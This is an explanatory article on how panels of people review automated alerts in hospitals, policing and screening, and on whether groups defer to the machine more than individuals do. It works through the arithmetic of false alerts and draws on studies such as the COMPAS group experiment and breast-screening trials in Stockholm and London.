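# Group review of AI alerts and the pull toward agreeing with the machine

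## How a group comes to judge an AI alert

An alert is an automated system's signal that a case may need action, for example because a patient may be deteriorating, a face on camera may match a wanted person, or the owner of an account may be planning violence. People usually decide what happens next. In hospitals, police forces and technology companies, the decision often falls to a panel, meaning two or more people who decide jointly. People usually hope a panel will catch more of the machine's mistakes than one person would, but members with private doubts may accept the machine's answer once they have to decide together. A panel shows drift when it agrees with the machine more often than its members would if they decided alone. Drift does the most damage when the machine is wrong.

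### From a score to an alert

For most alerts, a model scores a case from its data, and a score above a threshold that someone chose in advance triggers the alert. A typical example is the system at Kaiser Permanente Northern California, a hospital system, described in *Advance Alert Monitor Program* (2023) by the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ). Software scans the electronic records of patients outside intensive care, and a high enough score alerts staff up to 12 hours before a patient is likely to deteriorate. Between August 2016 and February 2019, patients reached the threshold in 43,949 of 548,838 hospital stays, or about 8%.

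Turning a score into a yes or no discards information, because a score just over the alert threshold produces the same alert as one far above it. Lowering the threshold catches more of the real cases but also flags more of the harmless ones. This raises sensitivity, the share of real cases that the system flags, and reduces specificity, the share of harmless cases that it doesn't flag.

A reviewer can't tell from sensitivity and specificity alone how likely a given alert is to be real. If 1% of 10,000 cases are real, a system with 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity flags 90 of the 100 real cases and 495 (5%) of the 9,900 harmless ones.

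| | Real | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 90 | 495 | 585 |
| No alert | 10 | 9,405 | 9,415 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

Only 90 of the 585 alerts are real, about 15%. This share is the positive predictive value, and in general

positive predictive value = (sensitivity × base rate) ÷ [sensitivity × base rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − base rate)],

where the base rate is the share of all cases that are real. The system in the example classifies 9,495 of the 10,000 cases correctly, so its makers could fairly call it 95% accurate, and yet 85% of its alerts are false. The error rate among harmless cases is small, but there are 99 harmless cases for every real one. If the base rate rises to 10%, the same system produces 900 true alerts and 450 false ones, and two alerts in three are real. An alert can therefore mean quite different things on two wards that run identical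 software.

A higher threshold reduces false alerts, but the system misses more real cases. If the threshold lifts specificity to 99% and cuts sensitivity to 70%, for example, false alerts fall from 495 to 99 and missed cases rise from 10 to 30.

People find this arithmetic hard, even when their job depends on it. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (Von Felten, Schöning and colleagues, 2025) gives the standard illustration. With a 1% base rate, a mammogram with 80% sensitivity and 90% specificity has a positive predictive value of only about 7%, but physicians often report the sensitivity instead. A panel member who makes that mistake in the example above will think an alert is 90% likely to be real when the true figure is 15%. Real clinical models also produce false alerts. Dutta, McMurry and Tasi (2026) warned that a high false-positive rate may limit the clinical usefulness of a model for sepsis,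 the body's life-threatening reaction to infection, unless hospitals choose the threshold carefully. TechTarget reported on a meta-analysis that found only modest real-world performance in prediction tools from Epic, a large supplier of hospital record systems.

Such a system is still useful. Reviewers find one real case in every six or seven of the 585 flagged files, compared with one in a hundred files read at random. But they should expect to dismiss most alerts, and they cannot judge their work by how often they are right. A panel that dismissed all 585 alerts unread would be right 85% of the time but would miss every real case among them.

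### Four forms of group review

Institutions that want more than one person to look at a case mostly use one of four arrangements, or some mixture of them.

In **separate readings with arbitration**, two people each examine the case alone, and a third decides if they disagree. The best-known setting is breast screening. The guideline of the European Commission Initiative on Breast Cancer (ECIBC) considers double reading of mammograms, in which a third reader may settle a disagreement or the two readers may discuss it. The guideline covers double reading both with and without the second reader knowing the first one's verdict. Only a second reader who doesn't know that verdict can give an independent judgement, meaning one that a person forms and records before seeing the machine's or a colleague's.

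In a **consensus meeting**, the members discuss the case until they agree on one answer. *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) studied a US county where teams of about five social workers meet each weekday morning to decide which reports of child abuse or neglect to investigate. One member typically looks up records while another types the main points into a shared document. In some cases the team also has an algorithm's risk score from 1 to 20, as advice on a case it would discuss anyway. In other settings, the group meets because of the alert. In the two emergency departments described in *Early clinical evaluation of a vendor developed pediatric artificial intelligence sepsis model* (2025), a score above the threshold interrupts a nurse and prompts the clinicians to call a "sepsis huddle".

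**Checking in sequence.** One person reviews the alert and passes it to the next. At Kaiser Permanente, a specially trained remote nurse reads the patient's chart. If the chart supports the alert, that nurse contacts a rapid-response nurse in the hospital, who takes it to the bedside team. AI companies use a similar chain for their own products. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes automated systems that flag accounts or conversations for possible violence. Trained reviewers then assess the activity in context and can dismiss it, act on it or escalate it for deeper investigation. OpenAI does not state how many people review a flag at each stage, or whether later reviewers see what earlier reviewers concluded.

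In a **vote**, each member chooses an outcome and a counting rule determines the group's decision. Parole panels in Texas have three members. According to the Texas Board of Pardons and Paroles' *Voting Options Brochure*, the first member votes and sends the case to the second. Two matching votes are final, so the third member's vote matters only when the first two differ. The panel has a score from 1 to 7 that combines a risk assessment with the severity of the offence, but no threshold triggers the review, and members may vote outside the Board's guidelines.

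These arrangements differ in what each person already knows when forming a view. In a chain, everyone after the first reviewer receives a case that the machine has flagged and a colleague has endorsed. In a meeting, members hear one another's opinions in whatever order people speak. Panels also differ in whether they see every case or only the flagged ones. A mammogram reader who sees every case can look at the image before any software output appears. A clinician called to a huddle by an alert knows the machine's output before opening the file, and even with care cannot then judge the case independently of it.

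### Automation bias and its two errors

Automation bias is relying on a machine's output instead of looking for evidence oneself. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) describes the two errors it most often leads to. A commission error is acting on a wrong output, as when a doctor treats a patient for sepsis because of a false alert that the chart contradicts. An omission error is failing to act because the machine raised no alert.

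In a study for NASA, reported in *Automation*, the psychologist Linda Skitka measured both in one experiment. She had 80 undergraduates carry out simulated flight tasks, watching gauges and a map and pressing buttons when certain events occurred. Half of them had an automated aid that announced events and told them what to do. Out of 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave a wrong instruction on six others. The gauges and the map were always right, and the students knew this.

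- *Omission:* students with the aid missed on average 2.44 of the six unannounced events, while students without it missed 0.18 of the same six.
- *Commission:* students with the aid followed 3.92 of the six wrong instructions, and almost a quarter of them followed all six.

The aided students still did better overall, with 88.67 correct responses out of 100 against 83.68 for the others. The aid was reliable on 88 of the 100 events. In effect, it raised the students' accuracy to about its own level but kept them from exceeding it, even though students without it caught nearly everything it failed to announce. The students were handling several tasks under time pressure, conditions quite different from those of a panel reviewing a file.

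Specialists judging a single image also make commission errors. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, which built up the system's credibility, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. Very experienced readers dropped from 82.3% to 45.5%, so experience reduced the effect but didn't eliminate it. The researchers had invented the suggestions and made them wrong far more often than a hospital would accept, so the size of the drop may be different in practice.

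The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked suggested annotations. They were less likely to correct wrong suggestions with an AI label when correcting them took extra work or when they already thought well of AI.

Omission errors are harder to study because the experimenter has to give people the chance to notice something unprompted. For this reason, *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), which compares cadets at the US Military Academy with the general public, could test only commission errors. Omissions may be more insidious in practice. *MDEF-AI*, a framework for evaluating clinical decision tools, suggests that clinicians treat the absence of an alert as positive evidence that a patient is safe, and that this inference grows stronger the more they trust the system. This claim is still theoretical, but the worked example shows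 why the habit would be hard to break. Of the 9,415 cases without an alert, only 10 are real. Someone who assumes that no alert means no problem will be right about 940 times for every time they are wrong, and will get very little practice at spotting the exceptions.

A panel that meets only when there is an alert cannot repair these omissions, however large, diverse or argumentative it is. In the example, ten real cases never reach the panel. It can judge, well or badly, only the 585 cases that do arrive.

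### Agreement is not in itself a mistake

A panel that confirms a true alert is right to agree with the machine, so agreement has to be measured separately for the machine's wrong and correct outputs. Over-reliance is the share of the machine's wrong recommendations that people accept, and under-reliance is the share of its correct recommendations that they reject. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of how researchers measure both, makes the same distinction and reserves "appropriate reliance" for people who can tell correct advice from incorrect and act on the difference. Under-reliance also does harm. Kahn and colleagues include a case involving the US Navy's AEGIS weapons system in which people were biased against the automation.

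The rate at which people agree with an AI doesn't show whether they override it in the right cases. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) illustrates this with an AI that is right two times in three and people who follow it two times in three. They get every decision right if they override it only when it is wrong, but just one in three if they override it only when it is right.

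The same thing can happen with the 585 alerts. Suppose two panels each confirm 150 of them. The first confirms 80 true alerts and 70 false ones, so its over-reliance is 14% and its under-reliance is 11%. The second confirms 30 true alerts and 120 false ones, so its over-reliance is 24% and its under-reliance is 67%. An auditor who looked only at how often each panel agreed with the machine would see no difference between them.

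The word "over-reliance" can also mislead because it seems to explain why an error happened. Someone may accept a false alert because the machine swayed them, or because the case looked real and they would have got it wrong unaided. Alberdi et al. (2009) caution that the word can lead people to try training or new procedures when the error may have other causes. It is safer to use the word only to count such errors.

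To separate the two, researchers ask for a person's judgement before they reveal the machine's. Von Felten and colleagues, using a scheme from earlier work, count a person as over-relying only if the person first judged correctly and then switched to follow wrong advice. They hold that nobody can infer reliance either way when the first judgement already matched the advice. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of pathologists, also measures cases in which wrong AI output overturns a correct first judgement. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) looks at cases in which the person and the AI first disagreed, and calculates acceptance separately for correct and incorrect advice.

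The two ways of counting can give very different figures. Without help, a reviewer might wrongly judge 40 of 100 harmless cases to be real. After seeing that the machine flagged all 100, the reviewer might judge those same 40 and 15 more to be real. Over-reliance as a plain share is then 55%, but the machine changed the answer in 15 of the 60 cases where it could have done so, or 25%.

Identifying drift also requires comparing the panel's decisions with those its members would have made alone. If a panel confirms 30% of false alerts and its members would each have confirmed 20% of them alone, the group has moved towards agreeing with the machine. If they would each have confirmed 30% anyway, the panel relies too much on the machine, but meeting as a group did not cause this.

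## Whether groups follow the machine more than individuals do

Drift is the share of the machine's outputs that panels accept, minus the share that similar people accept when they see the same outputs on the same cases but decide alone. Like reliance, it should be measured separately for wrong and correct outputs.

Some agreement with the machine is coincidence, so separating drift from automation bias requires a third rate, which is how often people's answers would match the machine's if they never saw its output. Suppose people working unaided match 40% of the machine's wrong answers, individuals who see those answers accept 50% of them, and panels accept 60%. Seeing the machine's answers then raised individuals' agreement by ten points, which is automation bias, and reviewing them as a group raised it by ten more, which is drift. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* attributes automation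 bias to people overlooking signs of an error or thinking the system's judgement is better than their own, and both can happen to someone working alone.

A panel may also have good reason to agree with the machine more often, for example if one member knows that it rarely errs on this kind of case and persuades the others. Agreement should then rise mostly when the machine is right. If it rises just as much when the machine is wrong, the panel has become more willing to follow the machine but no better at judging when to do so.

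Observing a group is not enough to tell whether its members are following the machine or one another. In *Competent but Rigid* (2023), teachers evaluated essays in groups that included an AI system as a member. The paper warns against concluding that the teachers trusted the AI too much, because they were also influencing one another. One participant began to doubt their own view after seeing that the AI's decision matched a colleague's. Both the AI and the colleague contributed to that doubt, and measuring the group's effect would require a comparison with people working alone.

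### Predicting reoffending, alone and in groups

Chiang, Lu and colleagues (2023) compared groups with individuals in *Are Two Heads Better Than One in AI-Assisted Decision Making?*. They recruited 326 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and asked them to predict whether criminal defendants would reoffend within two years. Each profile listed eight facts about the defendant, such as age, race, earlier crimes and current charge. The researchers also showed the prediction of COMPAS, a commercial risk tool that several US states have used, next to each profile. COMPAS scores defendants from 1 to 10, and the researchers presented scores of 5 or more as "will reoffend".

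Everyone first practised on eight defendants and learned after each one what had really happened. COMPAS was right on five of the eight, so participants knew that it made mistakes. Then 93 people judged six more cases alone, while 233 did so in groups of two or three (92 groups in total). Group members talked in a text chat and could move on only when they had all chosen the same answer. Each correct answer earned a bonus of $0.40.

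Overall reliance, the share of all predictions that people agreed with, was higher for groups (0.73) than for individuals (0.60). Groups also had higher over-reliance (0.68 vs. 0.53) and lower under-reliance (0.24 vs. 0.37). All three differences were statistically significant. Accuracy did not differ significantly between groups (57.8%) and individuals (55.3%).

Majority voting alone would not produce such a large gap in over-reliance. If three people each independently have a 53% chance of accepting a wrong prediction, a majority will accept it about 54% of the time.

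Chiang and colleagues also ran a pilot in which people judged the same pool of cases without seeing the machine's predictions. They were right 47.5% of the time and matched COMPAS 42.3% of the time. COMPAS was right on 56.7% of the pool. From these figures we can work out how often unaided people matched its correct and its wrong predictions. Let *x* be the share of all cases in which COMPAS was right and the person agreed, and *y* the share in which COMPAS was wrong and the person agreed. Then *x* + *y* = 0.423. People are right when they match a correct prediction or disagree with a wrong one, so *x* + (0.433 − *y*) = 0.475. Solving gives *x* ≈ 0.233 and *y* ≈ 0.191, so unaided people matched about 41% of the correct predictions and 44% of the wrong ones. The table lists these derived figures beside the published results.

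| | Alone, prediction hidden | Alone, prediction shown | In a group, prediction shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed with wrong predictions | 44% (derived) | 53% | 68% |
| Agreed with correct predictions | 41% (derived) | 63% | 76% |
| Agreed overall | 42% | 60% | 73% |
| Answered correctly | 47.5% | 55.3% | 57.8% |

Showing the prediction to individuals raised their agreement by 22 points when it was correct and by 9 when it was wrong, so they followed it somewhat selectively. Working in a group raised agreement by a further 13 points when the prediction was correct and 15 when it was wrong, so the extra agreement was not selective. This pattern fits drift rather than justified trust, although the pilot used different people and the derived figures are approximate.

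### What the groups said to one another

The chat logs suggest how this happened. Each chat began with an automatic message giving the COMPAS prediction, and many groups started by discussing it. One member opened with "I agree with the machine prediction." Others repeated the prediction later, which reminded the group of it. Some used it to support a view they had already argued for, and some argued against it. Several groups never mentioned it.

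Groups also used the machine to settle disagreements. In one group, a member thought that a man who had stolen a car might reoffend, and another thought he would not. A third wrote, "Well I guess since we can't agree, let's just go with the machine." The member who thought he might reoffend then gave way. People working alone have no colleagues to disagree with, so they don't need the machine to break ties.

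People may accept a machine in this role because it has no side in the argument. *Algorithm Aversion in Joint Decision-Making* (Ulqinaku, Cakanlar and Sarial Abi, 2025) reports five studies of consumers choosing between human and algorithmic recommenders. People were less averse to the algorithm when they chose jointly than when they chose alone, because joint decisions made them care more about neutrality. They were more likely to use it when their goals differed. These choices had far less at stake than a patient's treatment or a person's arrest.

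A confident objection could overturn the machine. In another group, the first speaker said that a case could go either way and that the machine predicted reoffending. A second disagreed, pointing out that it was only the defendant's second offence and that the first was a juvenile one. The other two then agreed with the objector. Chiang and colleagues conjecture that groups follow the machine when every member has a weak opinion and the opinions conflict, but reject it when one member disagrees strongly. (The same team later tested an artificial devil's advocate in such groups.)

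The confidence ratings fit this account. Individuals were much less confident in their answers when they had gone against the machine, and groups showed no similar drop. Groups rejected wrong predictions less often than individuals did, but when they did, their members rated their confidence at 4.09 out of 5 on average, compared with 3.81 for individuals.

The make-up of the group may matter too. An earlier task measured how much each person's predictions depended on a defendant's race and on the seriousness of the charge. Chiang and colleagues classed a group as highly diverse if even its two most similar members leaned in opposite directions. The 13 highly diverse groups agreed with the machine 60% of the time, like the individuals, while the other 79 agreed 75% of the time. The diverse groups were not reliably more accurate. The difference in agreement needs further research because so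 few groups were highly diverse. It could also reflect group size, because pairs meet the definition more easily than groups of three, in which every member must lean in the opposite direction from both of the others.

### How far the result reaches

The participants were anonymous lay people who met once and had little reason to care what the others thought of them. They did a task that is hard for anyone, with help from an algorithm that was only slightly better than a coin toss on these cases. Professionals might rely on the machine less because they know more, or follow their colleagues more because they have to work with them again.

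No one recorded a private verdict before seeing the machine's prediction, so the experiment cannot show which members changed their minds. Every group also worked with the machine, so the experiment cannot rule out that discussion alone produced some of the groups' extra agreement with it. Discussion may lead people towards obvious cues, such as a long criminal record, and COMPAS may also rely on these.

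The assignment to groups also did not go as planned. The researchers had meant 22 of the 93 individuals to join groups, but no group formed in time for them, and 43 of the 92 groups had lost a member. The two sets of participants had performed about equally well during practice, which makes a serious imbalance less likely.

Field evidence does not settle whether groups follow the machine more than individuals do. In Grimon and Mills's child-protection trial, teams of social workers improved their choices without mechanically following the risk score. But teams made every decision, so the trial provides no comparison with how their members would have decided alone.

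### When extra agreement pays

The groups in the COMPAS experiment accepted more of the machine's wrong predictions than individuals did, and more of its correct ones. Whether that improves their decisions overall depends on how often the machine is right. Chiang and colleagues did not calculate how accurate the machine must be for the two effects to balance, but readers can do so from the published rates.

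Let *a* be the share of the machine's recommendations that are correct. Groups rejected 13 percentage points fewer of the correct ones (0.37 − 0.24) and accepted 15 points more of the wrong ones (0.68 − 0.53). The groups' advantage in accuracy is therefore

0.13*a* − 0.15(1 − *a*) = 0.28*a* − 0.15.

The predicted difference in accuracy is zero when *a* = 0.15 ÷ 0.28, or about 54%. Groups' extra agreement with COMPAS makes them more accurate than individuals when *a* is above that level and less accurate when it is below. The large difference in reliance made little difference to accuracy because COMPAS was right on 56.7% of the cases in the experiment, just above the break-even point. The formula predicts a gain of about one percentage point.

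The 54% is a rough figure, since the variation between participants implies a margin of error from about 30% to almost 80%. It also holds only if people would accept and reject recommendations at the same rates when the machine is much better or worse, which is unlikely. At those rates, with a machine that is right 90% of the time, groups would be right in about 72% of cases and individuals in 61%, so both would do better to follow the machine every time.

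Participants saw both positive and negative predictions from COMPAS, but a panel that meets only when there is an alert sees only the machine's positives. For such a panel, the figure to compare with 54% is the positive predictive value, which was 15% in the earlier example.

If reviewers handled those 585 alerts at the rates from the COMPAS experiment, panels would confirm about 12 more of the 90 real cases and about 74 more of the 495 false ones than individuals would. That is roughly six extra false confirmations for each extra real case. This could be acceptable if a confirmation leads to another blood test and a missed case leads to a death, but it looks much worse if a confirmation leads to an arrest.

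### Studies that found no drift

Aviation researchers asked a similar question in the 1990s, when most studies of automation bias had looked at people working alone. Skitka, working with Kathleen Mosier of NASA's Ames Research Center, compared 48 students working alone with 48 two-person crews on the simulated flight tasks described earlier. As before, the aid failed to announce six events and gave six wrong instructions. In each crew, the "pilot" pressed the buttons, and the "co-pilot" helped watch for events while solving multiplication problems.

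Adding a second person did not significantly increase or reduce errors. Across all conditions, participants missed an average of 1.85 of the six unannounced events and followed 3.25 of the six wrong instructions. If both crew members had watched independently, each as well as the average participant, and spoken up about whatever they saw, a crew would have missed only about 0.6 of the six events. The published version, *Automation bias and errors* (Skitka, 2000), reports that crews and solo performers were equally likely to make either kind of error.

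Skitka also tested three kinds of training. Some participants learned that they could check the aid's instructions against the gauges, and others learned that they must. A third set learned that they must check and also learned about automation bias and the two kinds of error it causes. Those taught about the bias followed 2.59 wrong instructions on average, compared with 3.84 for those who learned only that they could check and 3.31 for those who learned only that they must. No form of training reduced omissions. Adding the word "Verify" to each instruction on the screen reduced neither kind of error.

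This kind of crew differs from a panel because the pilot could act without the co-pilot's consent. The two never had to agree on an answer, so there was no deadlock to resolve by deferring to the machine. A parallel NASA study with real pilots also found automation bias in two-person crews, but it had no solo pilots for comparison.

More recent evidence points the other way from the COMPAS experiment. Natali, Marconi and colleagues, in *Humans in the Group, Computers in the Coop*, gave 19 logic puzzles to 22 master's students working alone and to teams of four. The students saw answers that seemed to come from a chatbot, but the researchers had written them in advance, 13 correct and 6 wrong. They made the first nine correct to build trust.

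In a study by Natali and colleagues, every participant recorded a private answer before seeing the chatbot's. Some teams then saw the chatbot's answer and discussed the puzzle, while others agreed on a group answer before consulting the chatbot. The researchers counted automation bias only when a correct first answer became a wrong final answer after wrong advice. Automation bias was lower in teams than among individuals, and lowest in teams that talked first. Those teams were also more likely to keep a wrong answer when the chatbot had the right one. Final accuracy was 79% for teams that saw the chatbot's answer first, 75% for teams that talked first and 69% for individuals.

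This is weak evidence about review panels in general. The paper reports six teams, though its error counts fit seven, and either number is very small. The first answers also differed in kind, since individuals gave their own and the teams that talked first gave the result of a discussion. One member can demonstrate the answer to a logic puzzle to the rest, but nobody can demonstrate in a chat room that a defendant will not reoffend, and a reviewer can seldom prove on the spot that an alert is false.

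Pairs can also give outside advice less weight than individuals do. In Julia Minson and Jennifer Mueller's *The Cost of Collaboration* (2012), people made numerical estimates alone or in pairs, then saw other people's estimates and could revise their own. The experiment had 252 participants, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Collaboration Can Breed Overconfidence*. Individuals gave the outside estimates a weight of about 32%, and pairs about 20%. At those weights, after an initial estimate of 40 and an outside estimate of 60, an individual would move to about 46 and a pair to 44. Pairs were more confident in their own estimates, which helped to explain why they moved less. Their final answers would have been more accurate if they had moved as far as individuals did.

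Critics replied that pairs should move less toward outside advice. An outside estimate is one of two opinions for an individual but one of three for a pair, so individuals should give it half the weight and pairs a third. By that standard, individuals and pairs discounted advice about equally. Minson and Mueller (2013) answered that two people who talk before either writes down an estimate do not have independent opinions. The pairs' joint estimates missed by 40.4 percentage points, while simple averages of two people working separately missed by 34.4. Given those errors, pairs should have given an individual's estimate a weight of about 53%.

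The advice in that experiment came from other people, after the pair had committed to an answer. In the COMPAS experiment the machine's prediction came first. This difference in order may explain much of the conflict between the two results. Larson, Tindale and Yoon (2020), in *Advice taking by groups*, proposed that groups that have already reached a consensus discount advice more than individuals do, while groups that have not, and whose members disagree, discount it less. Their experiment supported most of the hypotheses they tested. If they are right, a panel with a settled view will resist the machine, while a divided one will use it to reach agreement.

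### The argument for drift

The argument that panels drift towards the machine has five premises.

1. Members see the machine's verdict before they form their own. It then shapes what they look for in the file and what they say first. *Timing of Algorithmic Advice*, a working paper from the business school INSEAD, reports two experiments in which teams took up advice more readily when it came early, and put less effort into making sense of the problem together. Early advice improved their decisions overall, but with a poor algorithm the combination made their performance worse.

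2. Disagreeing is costly. A member who contradicts an alert has to give reasons, prolongs the meeting and may be the one who dismissed a real case. Agreement requires no explanation. The COMPAS experiment offers no sign, however, that people follow the machine to have something to blame. Group members gave it more credit than individuals did for correct decisions, but no more responsibility for wrong ones.

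3. Early majorities win. If two of three members start out agreeing with the alert, the third will usually give way. By swaying a few first opinions, the machine can decide which side has the majority before anyone has argued the case.

4. Shared information dominates discussion. Everyone on the panel knows the score, but perhaps only one nurse knows that the patient's heart rate rose after a walk down the corridor. Groups tend to talk about what they all know. The COMPAS experiment could not test this premise, because all members of a group saw the same profile.

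5. Extra reviewers are not independent. Three people who have read the same score and the same file are likely to make the same mistake, so their agreement is weaker evidence than three separate judgements would be.

The drawbacks of disagreeing, the pull of a majority and the preference for shared facts strengthen whichever opinion is established first, whether or not it is the machine's. Only the first premise makes that opinion the machine's, and the lack of independence then leaves the panel with few ways to discover that it is wrong. The argument applies best to a panel that learns of a case through an alert and must agree on an answer. It applies much less to people who have committed to their own verdicts beforehand, as the puzzle teams and the estimating pairs had. The same pressures can also work against the machine, because a ward team that has seen many false alerts may expect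 another and could then dismiss a real one.

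## When review panels discount the machine

The strongest field evidence against a general drift comes from breast screening, where panels of radiologists often discuss AI alerts on mammograms that their colleagues have read as normal. In a large Swedish trial, the panels dismissed about 19 in 20 of these alerts. The screening studies don't compare panels with the same radiologists deciding alone, so they can't measure drift directly. But if panels generally leaned strongly towards the machine, these panels should not have rejected its alerts so often.

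### The Stockholm trial

Dembrower, Crippa and colleagues (2023), in *Artificial intelligence for breast cancer detection in screening mammography in Sweden*, reported the main results of ScreenTrustCAD, a trial with 55,581 women at a Stockholm hospital. Two radiologists read each mammogram without seeing each other's verdict, and software from the company Lunit also read it. If any of the three flagged the image as abnormal, it went to a panel of two radiologists, not necessarily the same two, who decided whether to recall the woman for further tests. No one could see the software's score or the area it had marked until this stage.

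*Human-AI Interaction in the ScreenTrustCAD Trial*, a later analysis of 54,991 women published by Dembrower, Crippa and colleagues in March 2025, breaks down the panels' decisions by the source of the flag. The last column of the table is calculated from the paper's counts.

| Who flagged the mammogram | Flags | Panel recalled | Cancers found | Cancers per 100 recalls | Cancers per 1,000 flags |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
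| Software only | 1,886 | 86 (4.6%) | 19 | 22 | 10.1 |
| One radiologist only | 1,858 | 263 (14.2%) | 9 | 3.4 | 4.8 |
| Software and one radiologist | 632 | 244 (38.6%) | 61 | 25.0 | 96.5 |
| Two radiologists, not the software | 629 | 360 (57.2%) | 9 | 2.5 | 14.3 |
| All three | 484 | 400 (82.6%) | 137 | 34.2 | 283 |

(The groups add up to 1,353 recalls, although the paper gives a total of 1,348. The difference is too small to matter here.)

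In the first two rows, one reader had flagged the image and two had not. Panels recalled three times as many women when the lone flag came from a radiologist as when it came from the software. They also favoured their colleagues when two readers had flagged the image and one had not, recalling 57.2% of women if both flags came from radiologists but 38.6% if one came from the software. Yet cancer was ten times as common among the women recalled after flags from the software and one radiologist.

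Flags from one radiologist alone were a poor guide to cancer, leading to 4.8 detected cancers per 1,000 flags, about the same rate as among all the women in the trial. Flags from the software alone led to about twice as many per 1,000, even though panels acted on so few of them.

The panels' scepticism was also useful. In the main results, pairing one radiologist with the software produced 21% more flags than pairing two radiologists. After the panels filtered the flags, the pairing with software led to 4% fewer recalls and still found 4% more cancers.

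### What the higher yield suggests

The panels seem to have held the software's flags to a stricter standard. To see why, let *p* be a woman's chance of having cancer, *b* the benefit of finding a cancer now and *h* the harm of recalling a healthy woman. Recalling her is worthwhile if *pb* is greater than (1 − *p*)*h*, which means

*p* > *h* ÷ (*h* + *b*).

If *b* is 30 times *h*, a panel should recall any woman whose chance of cancer is above 1 in 31, or about 3%. That threshold is the same whether the software or a radiologist flagged her. Of the women recalled after the software alone flagged them, 22% had cancer, compared with only 3.4% of those recalled after one radiologist alone did, so the panels appear to have wanted much stronger evidence before they acted on the software's flags.

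This inference isn't secure, because the yield is an average over all the women recalled, while the standard determines only which borderline cases the panel recalls. Suppose a panel recalls every woman whose chance of cancer is at least 3%. If it recalls 100 women flagged by a radiologist, and each has a 3% chance, it will find about three cancers. If it recalls 100 women flagged by the software, and 60 have a 3% chance while 40 have a 50% chance, it will find about 22 cancers. These yields are close to those in Stockholm, even though the panel applied the same standard to everyone.

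This could explain the whole gap only if the software's flags fell into two quite distinct groups. That seems unlikely, since two experienced radiologists had already read all these images as normal and few of them can have contained an obvious cancer. A stricter standard is the more natural explanation, but according to AuntMinnie's *Do radiologists trust mammography AI software?*, Dembrower and colleagues acknowledge that the low recall rate might reflect signs that are harder for a radiologist to see, and not mistrust.

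Counting cancers per flag avoids the problem with averages, but the counts are incomplete. Only the women the panels recalled had further tests, so nobody yet knows how many of the others had cancer. Panels dismissed 1,800 flags that only the software had raised. If 1% of those women had cancer, the panels missed 18 cancers, nearly as many as the 19 they found. Dembrower and colleagues planned a 23-month follow-up to look for such cases.

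The numbers are also small. The difference between 19 cancers in 1,886 flags and 9 in 1,858 falls just short of statistical significance, and it shrinks if we count only invasive cancers, leaving out those that have not spread beyond the milk ducts. Diagnostic Imaging's *AI-Initiated Recalls After Screening Mammography Demonstrate Higher PPV for Breast Cancer* gives the yield of invasive cancer as 13% for the software's flags and 3.07% for one radiologist's. That implies ten or eleven invasive cancers for the software and about eight for the radiologist, from nearly equal numbers of flags.

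### Counting the cancers that panels dismissed

A British study could count the missing cancers because it used old mammograms. In *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, Warren, Venton and colleagues (2026) used the records of 45,602 women from two London screening centres, covering the 39 months after each woman's mammogram. One arm kept the original two readers' verdicts, and the other replaced the second reader with software from Google. Pairs drawn from 22 screening specialists then settled the cases that needed arbitration in each arm.

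The software flagged 3,124 healthy women whose cases went to arbitration, and the pairs overruled it on 2,307 of them. They wrongly agreed with it on the other 26%, which is their over-reliance rate. They also overruled it on 93 women who did have cancer. In 80 of these 93, the original screening had missed the cancer too, which was found only later, through symptoms or at the next screening round.

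The published percentages allow a closer comparison of how the pairs treated the two arms. This comparison works best at the second centre, where every flag went to a pair, even if both readers had raised it.

| Second centre | Two human readers | One human reader and software |
|---|---|---|
| Later-diagnosed cancers that a reader flagged | 29 | 63 |
| Of these, the pair recalled | 14 (48%) | 15 (24%) |
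| Share of false flags that the pair recalled | about 30% | about 25% |

The software more than doubled the number of these hard-to-see cancers that reached a pair, but the pairs recalled only one more of them. Pairs in the software's arm dismissed a slightly larger share of false flags and a much larger share of true ones. The counts are small, and the first reader's flags appear in both arms, so the exact percentages deserve little weight. Still, the result shows that pairs missed cancers because they relied too little on the software, which the Stockholm trial could only suggest.

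The pairs may still have been reasonable. Warren and colleagues knew where the cancer was in 84 of the 93 women, and in 36 of those the software had marked the wrong place. A specialist who looks at the marked area, sees healthy tissue and dismisses the flag has judged the visible evidence correctly. In another 20 women the software had marked the cancer but also other areas. Google's *How AI can improve breast cancer detection in the UK* concludes that research should build specialists' trust in the software. More accurate marks might do as much good, because greater trust alone would also lead panels to accept more false flags.

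### Results from other screening programmes

In two further studies, a panel received a machine's flags after human readers had finished. De Vries, Lip and colleagues (2026), in *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening*, studied 10,889 women in Aberdeen, where arbitrators saw the software's opinion only when it favoured a recall and the normal process had already decided against one. Lehnen, Polenske and colleagues (2026), in *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, studied 15,356 women at a German screening unit, using a design similar to Stockholm's. Subtracting their totals without the software from their totals with it gives the figures for each kind of flag. The table combines Stockholm's flags from one radiologist and from two to match these figures.

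| | Flags | Panel recalled | Cancers per 100 recalls | Cancers per 1,000 flags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stockholm, software only | 1,886 | 4.6% | 22 | 10.1 |
| Stockholm, radiologists only | 2,487 | 25.1% | 2.9 | 7.2 |
| Aberdeen, software only | 1,345 | 4.1% | 20 | 8.2 |
| German unit, software only | 861 | 17.3% | 6.7 | 11.6 |
| German unit, radiologists only | 1,041 | 39.8% | 3.1 | 12.5 |

Aberdeen's result is almost the same as Stockholm's. The German panel also recalled fewer women on the software's flags than on its colleagues' flags, but it was far more willing to act on the software. The gap in yield was also smaller and could be due to chance, since there were 10 cancers in one group and 13 in the other. Per flag, the software and the radiologists did about equally well. Lehnen and colleagues' results therefore support the idea that panels apply a double standard much less strongly.

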